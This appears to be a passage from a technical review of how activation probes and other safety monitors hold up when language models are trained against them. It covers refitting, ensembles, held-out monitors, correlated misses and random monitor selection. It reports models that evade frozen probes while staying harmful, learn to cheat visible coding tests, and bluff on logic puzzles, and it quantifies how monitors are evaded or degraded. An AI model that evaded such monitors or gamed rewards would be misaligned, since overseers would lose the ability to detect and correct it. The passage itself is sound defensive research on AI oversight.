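If a concept has disappeared, a separate model could still identify the background from the photograph (level 5). Fel and colleagues don't claim the list is complete. A model might spread a concept over several token positions, or over products of more than two features, and each case would need its own kind of probe.

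### Probes that follow the model during training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests most directly how a language model behaves when the probe keeps adapting. For harmfulness, Libon and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusals removed for 50 steps, using probes at layer 19. They used the loss given earlier, which is zero for any token with a probe score of −1 or lower. They averaged it over all answer tokens and added a term that kept the model close to its old behavior on ordinary instructions.

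They used either one linear probe or a group of sixteen nonlinear probes that raised an alarm if any member did. In some runs they froze the probes, in others they kept training them after every model update, and in the rest they fitted new ones from scratch after each update. Gradients flowed through the probes' scores in every case.

With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero while harm scores stayed above 0.40 on a 0-to-1 scale, for both models and every type of probe. Updated probes sharply reduced harm. The table gives harm scores on 40 new harmful requests, together with the AUROC of a linear probe fitted to the finished model.

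| Training | Harm, Mistral | Harm, Llama | New probe's AUROC, Mistral | New probe's AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Linear probe, fitted from scratch each time | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Sixteen nonlinear probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

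The AUROCs in the last two columns hardly change from row to row, although the behavior changes greatly. A high AUROC for a new probe is evidence that harmfulness is still readable, but not that the training worked, since new probes score just as well after the frozen-probe runs that left most of the harm in place.

The frozen probes failed largely because the scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together below a fixed threshold. A new threshold would correct this, but when Fel and colleagues repeated the training, the original probe's AUROC also fell, which means the probe had become worse at ranking harmful answers above harmless ones. The updated linear probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees over training.

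The same repetition supports the contrast between frozen and updated probes. Harm stalled between 0.53 and 0.62 with a frozen probe and fell to between 0.05 and 0.07 with an updated one. But by then the models trained with updated probes answered only 36% to 52% of safe prompts. Libon and colleagues report that their models refused at most 6% of safe prompts, but they had selected versions that kept at least 95% of their general ability. How strong the penalty is and when training stops evidently matter as much as whether the probe is updated.

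### What the trained models wrote

At the chosen checkpoints, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the answers to harmful requests, so the low harm scores don't show that the models had learned to decline. Most of the other answers changed the subject, imitated a harmful answer without any real content, or were broken text, which was especially common with Mistral. When asked for a bomb tutorial, one model wrote a recipe for a dish it called a bomb.

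A newly fitted probe gave the word "bomb" its highest score in that recipe. Libon and colleagues take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable. But the probe could equally be reacting to a dangerous word in a harmless text, a weakness that studies of textual evidence found in other probes.

The results for honesty are cleaner. The researchers trained the reasoning model Qwen3-14B with updated probes on examples in which instructions told a model to deceive. They then tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe, 0.70 with a group of nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a group of linear ones. The answers stayed coherent, and the models challenged false premises instead of drifting off topic.

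With 100 prompts, the standard error on each of these shares is about 0.05, so the ranking of the three probe types is uncertain. The researchers also picked the most honest checkpoint using the same prompts they report results on, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would on new prompts.

The reduction in harm also survived two standard attacks on language models, and the models trained with updated probes had harm scores of at most 0.14. Neither attack took the probes into account, and the paper says the results cannot establish security. Further training on 400 harmless conversations, a milder intervention, did much more damage, raising the harm score of the Llama model trained with sixteen updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with its usual safety training, stayed at 0.12.

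A customer who adapts such a model for a harmless purpose could therefore bring back the harmful behavior when the original probe's accuracy may be close to chance.

The monitorability claimed in the paper's title requires refitting the probe, and how well a refitted probe works depends on the data. New honesty probes had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on examples like those used to fit them. On MASK, where the researchers measured the gain in honesty, the AUROC was 0.69 to 0.72 after training. Monitoring was already weak there before training, with an AUROC of 0.73, and training made it only slightly worse.

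### Refitting too rarely or too often

An experiment by Fel and colleagues with a small artificial network suggests that refitting more often to follow a moving concept can backfire when each refit also changes what training suppresses. The network had to give yes-or-no answers that depended on several useful features and one unwanted feature. After ordinary training, the researchers erased the direction that encoded the unwanted feature and trained for another 6,000 steps. Every K steps, they found the feature's current direction and erased that one instead.

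They used R², the share of the unwanted feature's variation that a probe explains, to measure how well probes could predict the feature. They also erased the feature again and immediately measured the network's accuracy, to see whether its answers still depended on a linear encoding of the feature.

| | Refitting every 20 steps or more rarely | Refitting every 10 steps or more often |
|---|---|---|
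| R² of a linear probe | 0.90 to 0.93 | At most 0.014 |
| Accuracy just after a new erasure | About 0.50 | 0.80 |

The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the unwanted feature and 0.652 without it. With rare refits, the network rebuilt a linear encoding of the feature that a probe could easily find, and erasing it again also damaged useful features, as in the example with x₁ and x₂. With frequent refits, a linear probe found almost no trace of the feature, but the network's answers still reflected it. The network had encoded the feature in products with the useful features, and a nonlinear probe could read it with an R² of 0.99.

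A linear encoding starts to grow immediately because the output layer already reads the direction it appears in. A product code grows more slowly because it helps only if a later layer can decode it, and training doesn't push that layer to learn the decoding until the code is strong enough to be useful. Frequent erasures keep resetting the linear encoding to zero but don't affect the product code, so after several hundred steps the product code overtakes it.

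The product code existed before refitting. A nonlinear probe could read the feature just after the first erasure, and even in an untrained network, because ReLU units produce weak products of their inputs whatever their weights are. The code then grew stronger, and the later layer learned to use it. When the researchers removed the later layer, making the output a linear function of the erased activations, accuracy fell to chance.

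The boundary between 10 and 20 steps comes from a single seed and isn't a general rule. In a second version of the experiment, refitting every 20 steps led to the product code in all five seeds. For the first 500 steps, a linear probe could still read the feature just before each refit, with an R² of 0.89 to 0.98. By the end, the linear probe's R² had fallen to between 0.12 and 0.27, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.95 to 0.96. Ending the experiment at step 500 would have led to the opposite conclusion about refitting every 20 steps.

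So far, language models show little sign of this. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral for 400 updates against a probe that they refitted after every update. New linear probes still detected harmfulness with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, about the same gap as in a model trained without any penalty on harm.

One likely reason is that the small network needed the unwanted feature to answer correctly, so any pressure against a linear encoding favored another kind of encoding. A language model can instead lower a harmfulness penalty by writing a different answer. The harmlessness runs also penalized the concept rather than erasing it completely, and they lasted for hundreds of updates rather than thousands. A closer comparison to the small network would be a task that a model can complete only by doing what the probe penalizes.

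Refitting a monitor on a finished model carries none of this risk because it doesn't change the model, so a developer can do it as often as labels allow. The risk arises when the developer uses the refitted probe in further training. In that case, the developer could also fit a nonlinear probe at each refit and track the difference between it and the linear one. In the small network with frequent refits, that difference grew almost as large as the scale allows.

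### Who labels the examples

Every refit needs examples correctly labeled as showing or not showing the unwanted behavior. Reusing text that is already labeled takes the least work. Libon and colleagues fitted their harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from an existing dataset. For each refit, they ran the same answers through the changed model and kept the old labels. Fel and colleagues did the same with 4,706 conversations in their sycophancy experiment, without having the model write anything new.

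Reusing the original labels to refit a probe on a later version of the model is sound when the labels describe the text. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whichever model processes them. Reuse is less clearly sound when the labels describe what a model was doing. The sycophancy labels record that the original model gave up a correct answer in a certain conversation. When a later version processes that conversation, the text describes someone else giving in. A probe refitted on those activations may learn to recognize giving in within a transcript rather than to detect that the new version is about to give in. The same direction might represent both, but refitting alone doesn't show that it does.

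Old text also contains no examples of new behavior, so if training has taught the model a new form of cheating, a probe refitted on that text can score perfectly on it and still miss the cheating. Refitting on fresh answers from the current model avoids this problem, but someone has to judge those answers. For code, hidden tests like those Zhou and Tao used provide labels that don't depend on the monitor. For factual claims, Prasad and colleagues used web searches once, then relied on probes for routine checks. Both approaches work because an outside check is available, even though it is expensive.

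Fresh labels are much harder to collect when the behavior is rare. If a trained model misbehaves in one answer out of a thousand, collecting 750 new bad examples would mean checking about 750,000 answers. So the more training reduces misbehavior, the harder it becomes to refit the monitor to catch what remains.

An AI model can take over some of the labeling. Fel and colleagues tried this with a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. In the training images, every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, so the classifier could learn to spot the drain instead of the condition. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the image model's activations into features. For each of 120 features, they showed Claude Opus 5.5 the five images in which the feature was most active and asked whether the highlighted area was something other than evidence of the disease. In one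 version, the prompt never mentioned drains.

The classifier's worst-group accuracy was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on balanced data. Training with penalties based on the AI model's labels reached 56% or more in several cases. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The method also benefited from an unwanted feature that is visible in the picture to anyone who knows where to look.

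There is no such picture for lies and hidden goals. MASK labels an answer honest or dishonest by comparing it with the model's own answer when it isn't under pressure. If training also changed the unpressured answers, a model could contradict what it had learned and still be labeled honest.

Researchers can get around this by planting the behavior themselves, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with models that deny a hidden goal. They then know which denials are false. But those labels apply only to the model that received the planted goal. To refit a lie detector for a new version, a developer would have to plant goals in copies of that version, then hope that a probe fitted on the copies also detects a goal that nobody planted.

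## Ensembles and held-out monitors: whether monitors fail together

Refitting a monitor takes labeled examples, which are hard to get for rare or hidden behavior. A developer might therefore run several monitors and hope that at least one keeps working. They might also train against some monitors and hold others out to check whether the training really changed the behavior. Both plans assume that the monitors won't all fail on the same cases.

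### How shared misses add up

Suppose five monitors each miss 20% of bad cases. If their misses are independent, all five miss the same case 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, of the time. Now suppose half of each monitor's misses have a common cause, such as a topic absent from the data that all five learned from. All five then miss the 10% of bad cases affected by that cause. The remaining misses are still independent and add almost nothing, so the total is about 10%, some 300 times as high as before. Adding more monitors with the same weakness wouldn't bring it below 10%.

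For two monitors, the overlap depends on their miss rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their misses:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated misses. For any two of the five monitors with a common weakness, the overlap expected by chance is 4%, the actual overlap is about 11%, and ρ is 0.44.

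*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used this formula to study pairs of models judging whether the same claims are true. It tested 15 open models on five datasets. For each model, it compared the model's yes-or-no answers with a linear probe on its activations, setting the thresholds so that both methods accepted the same number of claims. A miss here means accepting a false claim, and it goes unnoticed if both models in a pair accept that claim.

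Pairs of text answers jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims, while pairs of difference-of-means probes jointly accepted 9.1%. Almost all of this improvement came from the probes being more accurate. The overlap expected if errors were independent fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, but the overlap beyond that hardly changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. Misses were about as correlated for probes (0.28) as for text answers (0.25). When the more accurate probe in a pair wrongly accepted a claim, the other rejected it only about two times in five. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, since they had labeled training data and the text answers didn't. Even so, it gives no sign that reading activations makes two monitors fail more independently.

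### Any alarm, several alarms or an average

The simplest way to combine monitors is to flag a case when any of them raises an alarm. This rule catches the most, but false alarms add up as well. Five monitors that each flag 1% of harmless cases, independently of one another, together flag 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. A compromise is to require a second alarm. *VSCOUT* (2026), a method for finding outliers in high-dimensional data, combines four indicators and flags a data point when at least two of them fire. Applied to the five monitors from the example above, the rules compare as follows:

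| Rule | False alarms | Misses, if independent | Misses, if half are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 4.9% | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| At least two of five | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.1% |
| All five | Almost none | 67% | 50% |

Requiring a second alarm before flagging a case lets about twenty times as many bad cases through if the monitors' misses are independent. If the misses are shared, the requirement removes 98% of the false alarms and lets almost no additional bad cases through, because nearly all the cases that get through are ones that no monitor catches. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) makes the general point that flagging on any alarm helps when the monitors' misses don't overlap, and requiring all alarms helps when their false alarms don't overlap.

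Combining real monitors can help less than hoped. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested all 21 pairs of seven monitors, four that read text and three that read activations. Each monitor's threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. The test set was deliberately hard, consisting of 344 harmful requests that a model had answered in at least one version.

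| Monitors | False alarms | Requests missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single monitor | 1% | 153 |
| The same monitor, looser threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| Best pair, any alarm, original thresholds | 1.8% | 108 |
| Best pair, any alarm, stricter thresholds | 1% | 163 |
| Best pair, averaged ranks | 1% | 133 |
| All seven, any alarm, stricter thresholds | 1% | 184 |

Adding a second monitor reduces the misses from 153 to 108, mostly because the pair is allowed more false alarms. The best monitor alone misses only 116 at the same false-alarm rate. When the pair is held to a 1% false-alarm rate, both monitors need stricter thresholds, and together they do worse than the better one alone.

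The false alarms of the two monitors in each pair hardly overlapped. Pairs of monitors set to 1% each flagged between 1.5% and 1.9% of ordinary prompts, close to the 2% expected if their false alarms were independent. Their misses overlapped more than chance predicts in 15 of the 21 pairs. An any-alarm rule works best with the opposite pattern, in which false alarms coincide and misses don't. But the pairs did badly mainly because of their stricter thresholds, not because their misses were correlated. Even if the best pair's misses had been independent, it would have missed 149 requests instead of 163, barely fewer than the single monitor's 153.

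Averaging the monitors' scores has a different effect, which is easiest to describe with a measure called d′ (d-prime). It is the distance between the average score of bad examples and the average score of good ones, in units of the standard deviation within each group:

d′ = (average for bad examples − average for good examples) / standard deviation

If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A d′ of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and values of 1, 2 and 3 give AUROCs of 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98.

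Averaging m equally good monitors leaves the distance between the groups unchanged but reduces the noise. If the noise in any two monitors has correlation r, the variance of the average is r + (1 − r)/m times that of a single monitor, so

d′ of the average = d′ / √(r + (1 − r)/m)

If each monitor has a d′ of 1.5 (AUROC 0.86), ten monitors with independent noise reach a combined d′ of 4.7 and almost never rank a negative example above a positive one. If their noise has a correlation of 0.5, ten monitors reach only 2.0 (AUROC 0.92), and even an unlimited number would reach only 2.1.

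Averaging can also hide a detection that only one monitor makes. If one monitor out of ten recognizes a rare kind of attack and scores it 0.95 while the others score it 0.05, the average is 0.14, which no sensible threshold would flag. Averaging therefore suits monitors that look for the same thing and make unrelated errors. When each monitor detects something the others can't, an any-alarm rule is a better fit, as long as the false alarms are tolerable.

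### Ten toxicity probes instead of one

Wehner and Fritz tested whether an ensemble of probes survives training better than a single probe. They fitted ten linear toxicity probes to layer 20 of Gemma-3-1B, each on a different set of 500 examples, and trained the model in two ways.

In preference training, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts, the probes scored them, and the model learned to favor the least toxic reply over the most toxic one. With ten probes, the score was the average of their probabilities. In direct regularization, the model learned to imitate toxic internet comments, while a penalty on the probe's score was meant to keep it from becoming toxic itself. For this method, Wehner and Fritz rotated through the ten probes, using one per batch, which had worked somewhat better than averaging them or picking one at random.

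They then measured three kinds of probes on the trained model: those used in training, two held-out probes from before training, and two refitted ones. The first row repeats the earlier run in which a text classifier chose the preferred replies.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
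| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Direct, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Direct, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Direct, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

In preference training, using ten probes instead of one raised the held-out AUROC from 0.938 to 0.994, so the held-out probes put 0.6% of pairs in the wrong order instead of 6.2%. Using ten probes didn't make the model less toxic. In direct regularization, ten probes did no better than one on either measure.

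Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary for anyone who can refit the probes after training. Their direct regularization results support this, since new probes reached 0.973 after training against a single probe, as good as anything else in those runs. The preference results support it less well, since refitting after training with one probe gave 0.926, which was no better than the held-out probes and well below the ten-probe run.

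That gap is weak evidence, because each row comes from one run of a small model and Wehner and Fritz describe the measurements as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 replies, so 14% means fourteen toxic replies. If the AUROCs come from a sample of that size, the sampling error on a value like 0.938 is about 0.04. The safest conclusion is that they found no large benefit from ten probes beyond what a developer could get by refitting. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* supports this, since using sixteen probes instead of one mattered less there than keeping the probes up to date.

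The two training methods also differ in their gradient path, which may explain part of the contrast. In preference training, the probes score replies before training starts, so no gradient passes through them to directly change the activations they read. In direct regularization, gradients do pass through the probes. As this difference would predict, the training probes did best after preference training (0.977 and 0.987) and worst after direct regularization (0.942 and 0.958). But the gradient path can't explain everything, because the text-classifier run also passed no gradient through a probe and has the lowest AUROCs in the table. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by their probe scores encourages the model to keep the features that the probes read. With only one seed, we can't tell which explanation is right.

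### Why similar probes give limited protection

A low cosine between two probes' weight vectors doesn't imply that the probes are less likely to share failures. Suppose two entries of an activation always have the same value. A probe that reads only the first entry and a probe that reads only the second have a cosine of 0, yet they give identical scores and miss the same cases. Wehner and Fritz take the average cosine of only 0.25 among the ten probes' weight vectors as a sign that the probes are less likely to share failures, but testing this requires counting the misses the probes have in common.

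A low cosine does offer some protection when gradients flow through the probes, and the linear model from earlier shows how much. Take m probes whose weight vectors have length 1 and whose pairwise cosines all equal c. The smallest change in the activation that lowers every score by t points directly away from the average weight vector. Its length is

t√(m / (1 + (m − 1)c))

With one probe, training has to make a change of size t. With ten probes that have a cosine of 0.25 between each pair, the change has to be 1.75t, and adding more such probes cannot raise it above 2t. Ten perpendicular probes would require 3.2t.

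The same calculation suggests that a held-out probe becomes a less independent check as a developer trains against more probes of the same kind. Suppose the developer holds out an eleventh probe, which also has a cosine of 0.25 with each of the others. Training against one probe until its score falls by t lowers the held-out score by 0.25t. Training against all ten until each score falls by t lowers it by 0.77t, because the average of the ten is close to what all probes of this kind have in common. The calculation assumes that training makes the smallest change that lowers the scores, which real training may not do. The held-out AUROCs after direct regularization, 0.947 with one probe and 0.943 with ten, are too close together to test the prediction.

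### Evaded monitors and degraded monitors

A held-out monitor can become less useful without anyone training against it, and it can do so in two ways. Training may produce bad behavior that scores too low to set off an alarm. In that case the monitor is evaded. Or the scores of bad and good examples may move closer together, so that the monitor is worse at telling them apart. Then it is degraded, and its d′ falls. A made-up monitor for cheating, with its threshold at 0.5, shows the difference:

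| | Average score, cheating | Average score, honest | Standard deviation | d′ | Cheating flagged | Honest work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 4 | 98% | 2% |
| Evaded | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 4 | 9% | 0% |
| Degraded | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1 | 98% | 84% |

Changing the evaded monitor's threshold to 0.25 is enough to fix it: it again flags 98% of the cheating and 2% of the honest work. No threshold can fix the degraded monitor, but a developer who looked only at how much cheating each monitor flags would keep that one.

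Researchers measured both effects by training Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on programming problems that reward cheating. Each program had to pass one visible test, which the model could do without solving the problem. In each run, the score of one monitor reduced the reward, and the researchers tracked what happened to the others. They had six monitors in all:

- Two used a weaker language model, Haiku 3, which had separated cheating from honest programs with an AUROC of 0.90 before training. One read only the program and the other also read the model's reasoning.
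- Two used a stronger model from DeepSeek in the same two ways, with an AUROC of 0.99.
- Two were linear probes, one for deception in general and one for cheating on these problems. Both read the text through a frozen copy of the original model, so any change in their scores had to come from what the model wrote.

Training against one monitor often changed how well the others worked, an effect called spillover. Its direction was hard to predict. Training against the stronger text monitor made most of the other monitors better at separating cheating from honest programs, while training against the weaker one made the probes worse. Training against a probe made all the text monitors considerably worse, perhaps more than it harmed the other probe. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the error bars are wide and most monitors also got slightly worse when training used no monitor.

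When the model learned to evade the weaker text monitor in one configuration, it also evaded that monitor in the other. The stronger monitor was very hard to evade. On the few occasions when the scores it gave to cheating fell a little, the weaker monitor's scores fell at least as much. If this also holds for larger drops, a weak held-out monitor is of little use as a check on training against a strong one, because anything that evades the strong monitor will also evade the weak one.

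In one run, the researchers trained the model against the weaker text monitor that read the reasoning and held out its stronger counterpart. The stronger monitor's d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, equivalent to a drop in AUROC from 0.996 to about 0.81. It still scored cheating programs high, but the model had begun to write about all its programs in a way that looked suspicious, so the honest ones scored high too. A developer who checked only whether the monitor still flagged known cheats would have missed the decline. The weaker monitors and the probes lost practically all their ability to tell honest programs from cheating ones.

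Across all the runs, evasion seems to have been more closely linked between monitors than degradation was. That is fairly good news, because evasion can be repaired by setting a new threshold, which is much easier than refitting the monitor. To set a threshold that flags 1% of harmless cases, a developer needs only harmless cases from the new model, which ordinary use supplies in plenty. The developer still has to find harmful examples to measure how many the recalibrated monitor catches.

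The monitors that degraded usually did so gradually, so checking them several times during training would give a better chance of catching the problem than a single test at the end. But adjusting the run whenever a held-out monitor looks worse brings back the selection pressure described earlier.

The experiments covered a few dozen runs of one model on one kind of task, and some of the estimated links between monitors could be zero. The results are better evidence that spillover happens than of which monitors affect which. Before relying on a held-out monitor, a developer should at least test whether it still works after the planned training.

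### Drift when no monitor takes part in training

A held-out probe can go wrong without spillover. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, with no monitor in the reward. Each puzzle gives facts and rules, and the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from them. The model received a fixed reward for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, even when the answer was wrong. It was rewarded for answering "underivable" only if it also correctly listed everything that does follow. When the second reward was too small relative to the first, the model learned to answer "derivable" almost every time.

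Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to predict from the activations at the end of the prompt whether the conclusion followed. It was right 99% of the time. They then applied it unchanged to the trained models.

| | Models that stayed honest | Ten models that learned to bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Average probe score, underivable puzzles | −18 to −9 | +2 to +13 |
| AUROC of the original probe | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
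| Accuracy of the original probe, old threshold | 91% to 99.6% | 51% to 73% |

The probe classifies a puzzle as "derivable" if it scores above 0. In the models that bluffed, it misclassified 55% to 98% of underivable puzzles. But derivable puzzles still scored much higher, averaging between +22 and +27, so a higher threshold would have separated the two groups again. New probes were right about 98% of the time. In the terms used above, ordinary training had evaded the probe but degraded it only a little.

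The probe's old threshold worked when the model answered honestly, but when the model bluffed, the probe's reading mostly matched the bluff. The linear model predicts this for a probe whose direction lies close to the output direction. This failure is especially serious for a monitor because a developer who tested the probe only on honest models would miss it.

Updates to deployed models can cause a similar problem. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested probes that screen for harmful content after developers updated the underlying model. The false-alarm rate missed its target at the old threshold. But refitting the probe changed the AUROC by a median of no more than 0.01, so the old probe's direction was still about as good as a new one.

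The same paper cites a repair for compressed models that needs no labels and subtracts the new model's average activation before applying the old weights. If an update adds the same vector a to every activation, every score changes by w·a, and the subtraction cancels that change exactly. The repair would work less well for the bluffing models, because the shift mainly affected the underivable puzzles and an average over all puzzles captures only part of it.

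Larger changes to a model can also leave a probe's ranking intact. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a model trained on about 800,000 examples produced with a stronger reasoning model. The difference of means between harmful and harmless requests rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by at most 0.03 on the main test set and 0.05 on another. The amount of rotation didn't predict how much the AUROC changed. Tsatsos compared only AUROCs, so the results don't show whether a threshold from the base model would still have worked.

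These studies suggest that training without using a probe usually shifts the probe's scores more than it damages their order. Wehner and Fritz's run with the text classifier, where held-out probes fell to 0.866, is a possible exception. A held-out probe needs at least a new threshold after every round of training. Otherwise, the members of an ensemble can fail together even if they rank cases quite differently, because a single update can push all their scores below their old thresholds.

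### Which differences between monitors help

Developers often try to make monitors independent by varying something convenient, such as the random seed, the training examples or the company that made the model. The evidence that any of these works is weak. Gorbett and colleagues refitted the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the data. The correlation between the probes' misses fell by 0.043 for logistic probes and didn't fall for difference-of-means probes. The share of false claims that both probes accepted didn't change for either type.

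With difference-of-means probes, using models from different families helped a little more. The correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, and the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, that share was slightly higher for models from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. For individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it depends far more on which two models are paired than on whether they come from different families.

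The formula for joint misses shows why such a drop in correlation has so little effect. If two monitors each miss 20% of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of cases get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Improving both monitors so that they each miss 15% reduces it to 6.8%, even if the correlation stays at 0.36. A more accurate second monitor is therefore often a better choice than a more unusual one.

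Work on other uses of language models gives similar results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, cites a study by Ron and colleagues in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as independent failures would predict. The paper recommends measuring the correlation between models' failures directly, and again whenever a model changes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that differences in the meaning of models' outputs don't by themselves show whether the models will fail independently, so two monitors can explain their verdicts very differently and still make the same mistakes.

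Measuring shared errors normally requires labels, but Gorbett and colleagues detected some without them. They showed each monitor a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two monitors accept both claims, they share at least one error, whichever claim is true. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the dataset, and between 5% and 77% of those in probes. The check can't detect the rest because, without labels, two monitors that accept the false claim and reject the true one look the same as two monitors that are right. A low count therefore doesn't show that the monitors fail independently.

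All these measurements describe a fixed model. Monitors that miss different cases now may still fail together after training if the same change in the model makes all of them less accurate. Whether this happens depends on what each monitor takes as input. The six monitors in the Qwen3-8B experiments included two language models and two kinds of probes, but all six took only text as input, because the probes ran on a frozen copy of the model. A change in how the trained model wrote could therefore affect all of them. A probe on the trained model's own activations would have added another source of evidence, but also the risk of drift that Bottman and Oblomkov found.

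Ten probes fitted to different samples at the same layer have the same problem in a more extreme form. Anything that shifts the concept's representation at that layer shifts it for all ten. Putting the probes at different layers wouldn't necessarily help, since in Fel and colleagues' experiments an attached score at layer 19 damaged probes from about layer 6 onward.

The hidden tests that Zhou and Tao used come much closer to a separate check. They run the program and use neither the activations nor what the model writes about its work. They can't detect cheating that nobody wrote a test for, but training that shifts a probe's scores or changes how the model describes its programs doesn't make a broken program pass.

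## Choosing monitors at random

A developer with several monitors can pick one at random for each case instead of running them all, so that an opponent that has adapted to one monitor may face another. The opponent might be a user looking for a prompt that raises no alarm, or a training process that adjusts the model to reduce a penalty based on the monitor's score.

### The detection game

The defender gives each monitor i a probability qᵢ. The opponent knows these probabilities but not the result of the draw, and picks the change that is least likely to raise an alarm. If monitor i catches change c with probability dᵢ(c), the overall chance of catching it is

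D(c) = Σ qᵢ dᵢ(c)

The defender chooses the probabilities that make the lowest D(c) as high as possible. Take two monitors and three possible changes:

| | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Monitor B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Even random draw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Both, any alarm, independent misses | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Suppose first that only changes 1 and 2 are possible. A defender who always uses monitor A guarantees a detection rate of 0.1, because an opponent who knows this will pick change 2. Choosing between the two monitors with equal probability guarantees 0.5. Uneven probabilities guarantee less. For example, using A 70% of the time catches change 2 with a probability of 0.34. Running both monitors catches either change with a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91.

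Once change 3 is possible, the random draw guarantees only 0.2 and running both guarantees 0.36. A fixed monitor still guarantees 0.1, so the draw still helps, but much less.

Running both monitors and flagging a case when either one does catches at least as much as a random draw, however correlated their misses are, because it catches everything the drawn monitor would have caught. But it also raises more false alarms. The detection rate of an even draw is exactly halfway between the rates for flagging when either monitor does and flagging only when both do. For change 1, those rates are 0.91 and 0.09, which average 0.5. The same is true of false alarms, so if each monitor flags 1% of harmless cases, the draw also flags 1%.

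Random selection also saves computation, which matters when each monitor is a language model that has to read the whole conversation. A linear probe takes almost no computation once the activations exist, so running one of ten probes instead of all ten saves very little.

The probabilities can be public, but which monitor is drawn has to stay secret until the opponent has committed to a change. An opponent who learns this before then faces a known monitor, and the guarantee drops back to 0.1.

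### Changes that defeat several monitors at once

Randomness helps when no single change defeats every monitor. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact formula for the benefit. It uses a classifier's adversarial risk, which is its error rate when an opponent who can alter each input by a limited amount makes the best allowed change to every one. The adversarial risk of a random draw from several classifiers equals the average of their individual risks minus a "matching penny gap", named after a guessing game with coins.

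For a single case, the gap is the chance of drawing an evadable monitor minus the highest chance that any single change evades the monitor drawn. Suppose the defender picks one of three monitors with equal probability. Each can be evaded, but the best change evades only two of them. The gap is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, so the opponent succeeds two times in three instead of every time.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give classifiers with parallel boundaries as an example where the gap is zero and randomness is useless. A single linear probe with a randomly chosen alarm threshold is an instance of this. Any change that lowers a bad case's score below the strictest threshold also puts it below all the others, so a random threshold does no better than the best fixed one.

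Probes with different directions do have a gap, but possibly a narrow one. Take the ten probes from the earlier calculation, with a cosine of 0.25 between each pair, and suppose a bad case scores t above every threshold. By the formula given there, evading one probe takes a change of t, evading three takes 1.41t and evading all ten takes 1.75t. The opponent's best option depends on how large a change is available:

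| Largest possible change | Known fixed probe catches | Random draw catches | All ten, any alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9t | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2t | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| 1.5t | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| 1.8t | 0% | 0% | 0% |

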